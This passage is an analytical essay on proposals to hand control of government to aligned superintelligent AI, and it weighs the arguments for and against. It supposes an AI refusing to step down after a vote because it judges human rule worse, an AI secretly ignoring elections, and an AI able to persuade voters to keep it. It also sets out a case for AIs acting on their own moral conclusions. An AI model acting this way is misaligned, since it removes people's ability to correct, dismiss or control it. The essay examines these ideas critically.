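Alexander had endorsed the plan in July in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and in October he defended handover, the idea behind its ending, in *Against Against Handover*, both published on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks critics confuse handover with successionism, which he calls very bad because it would kill people or override their interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first and expect aligned AIs in control to serve them well. Alexander thinks people resist this because they see the state as the highest expression of a nation's life, whereas he sees it as a service provider. He thinks we would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and that we should also let robots legislate if they kept better order.

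He also has a practical worry about leaving people in charge. Once machines have replaced the workers and soldiers who might refuse to help a tyrant, the defenders of democracy would have to stop every attempted coup forever. An AI that refused to obey a tyrant could be safer than any human commander.

Parekh's newsletter post on "handoverism", *AI* (2026), lists the five arrangements Alexander considers, from weakest to strongest: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the last, people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Forethought published a related argument that AIs should reflect carefully on morality and act on their conclusions, even where these differ greatly from present practice, so that the mistakes of the twenty-first century don't become permanent. People who agreed to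 live under such an AI couldn't know what they were agreeing to, because they couldn't know what it would conclude.

The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo brought the idea to a wider audience in November. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory, who didn't want humanity to lose control permanently but could see no other future once superintelligence existed. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under one, and when most of humanity would get to consent. She thinks the promised utopia is much closer to a dystopia. Parekh reports her estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of the view. She had been in San Francisco for three weeks, so her estimate is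 more an impression than a survey result.

Her question about consent shows where Alexander's comparison is weak. A town can dismiss its refuse collectors, and voters can remove a president, which is why it makes sense to call him their servant. An AI that nobody could dismiss would be a ruler, however well it served people. It would also make the kind of decision that a refuse-collecting robot leaves to people, such as what counts as rubbish.

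But his argument is stronger for people who have no meaningful vote. By one common measure, nearly three-quarters of the world's population lives under autocratic governments. If a benevolent AI replaced a brutal dictator, most of his subjects would gain a great deal and lose no power. Even in a democracy, a single vote almost never changes the result, but under a ruling AI citizens would lose the ability to change course together, for instance after discovering that a policy everyone admired has made them miserable.

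### Living well and deciding for yourself

Leaders of AI companies often mention Iain M. Banks's Culture novels when asked about a good future. The novels describe a civilisation in which benevolent artificial Minds make the important decisions and humans have almost everything they could want. Readers disagree about whether its people are free citizens or well-kept pets, and agreeing on how comfortable those people are wouldn't settle the question.

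Suppose an AI held elections every four years, ignored the results and governed so well that nobody suspected. People would be healthy, rich and convinced that they ruled themselves. Anyone who thinks these people would still be missing something values self-determination for its own sake, as well as for the good decisions it sometimes produces. John Stuart Mill similarly thought that a person's own way of laying out her life is best because it is her own, even if someone wiser could have planned one that was better in itself.

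There is some evidence that the public feels this way. In the October 2025 poll, 65 per cent of adults thought that replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, nearly as many as the 66 per cent who cited extinction. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that most Americans would still want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill attributes this to a lack of trust in AI. He may be right, and if so, some people would change their minds after years of good results. But distrust wouldn't explain an objection to an AI that everyone already believed to be better.

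People give up control all the time. They let pilots fly them and pension funds invest for them, and few feel diminished by it. But they chose to do so, can stop, and keep control of the rest of their lives.

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, came out against a handover. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said these limits could rise as safety improves and people become more capable. They suggested measuring progress with perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Those other tests would matter a lot, because skill at predicting text may be a poor guide to how easily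 a model could manipulate a parliament.

Dean Ball, also of OpenAI but giving his own views, argues in *The Silent Consensus* that refusing a handover may be difficult because competition between companies could end humans' leading role in commerce without anyone deciding that it should. Mowshowitz, who also opposes a handover, writes in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He thinks that if nobody has a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, it would be close to insane to keep trying to build one. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose are the beginnings of a plan, but they only work if every serious competitor accepts them.

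### Could people hand over less, or take it back?

People could hand power to an AI for a fixed term, such as ten years, after which it would step down unless they voted to renew. For the vote to be a real choice, they would have to keep enough human engineers, officials and soldiers in training to take over again, which people in a well-run society might soon consider a waste of money and effort. They would also have to trust the AI to obey the vote, since it would control the forces that could make it leave. A superhumanly persuasive AI might also be able to win every vote.

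A benevolent AI might have its own reason to stay in power. If it expected a million people to die under a worse human government, an AI that cared only about welfare would refuse to give up power, while one that also respected people's choices might warn them and then leave. Anyone designing a reversible handover would therefore need to decide in advance how far the AI should let people harm themselves, and what it should do when the harm would fall mostly on people who had voted to keep it.

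A partial handover would leave people with more control. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligence that only keeps the peace. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn it that the attack would fail and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. States would still deal with ordinary murders and disputes in their own way. This could prevent a great deal of suffering while restricting very little that most people want to do.

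But an AI strong enough to disarm Russia is strong enough to do almost anything else, so its limits would depend entirely on its values. The name of Alexander's weakest version recalls Turkey's army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's secular republic. The army removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and the regime that followed the first coup hanged the prime minister. An AI might keep to its role better than the generals did if its makers got its values right.

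Some people would want no part in any of this. In Banks's novels, whole groups leave the Culture when they disagree with it. On Earth, such people would need land, energy and a guarantee that nobody could outbid them for either, and their children would need the right to leave. Thirty per cent of American adults said superhuman AI should never be developed. If the same share of people worldwide agreed, about 2.5 billion people might want to live on this land. At a fifth of a hectare each, they would need 500 million hectares of cropland, more than all the land in the European Union. The real number could be much smaller, because many who oppose building a superintelligence might accept its medicine once it existed.

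Even a generous refuge for people who reject the AI's rule couldn't give them everything they wanted. The AI would probably still stop them from making biological weapons or a rival superintelligence, so they would live under at least some of its laws. They could refuse its government in most other respects, but they would still be exposed to the risk of creating it, because the border wouldn't protect them if the AI were misaligned.
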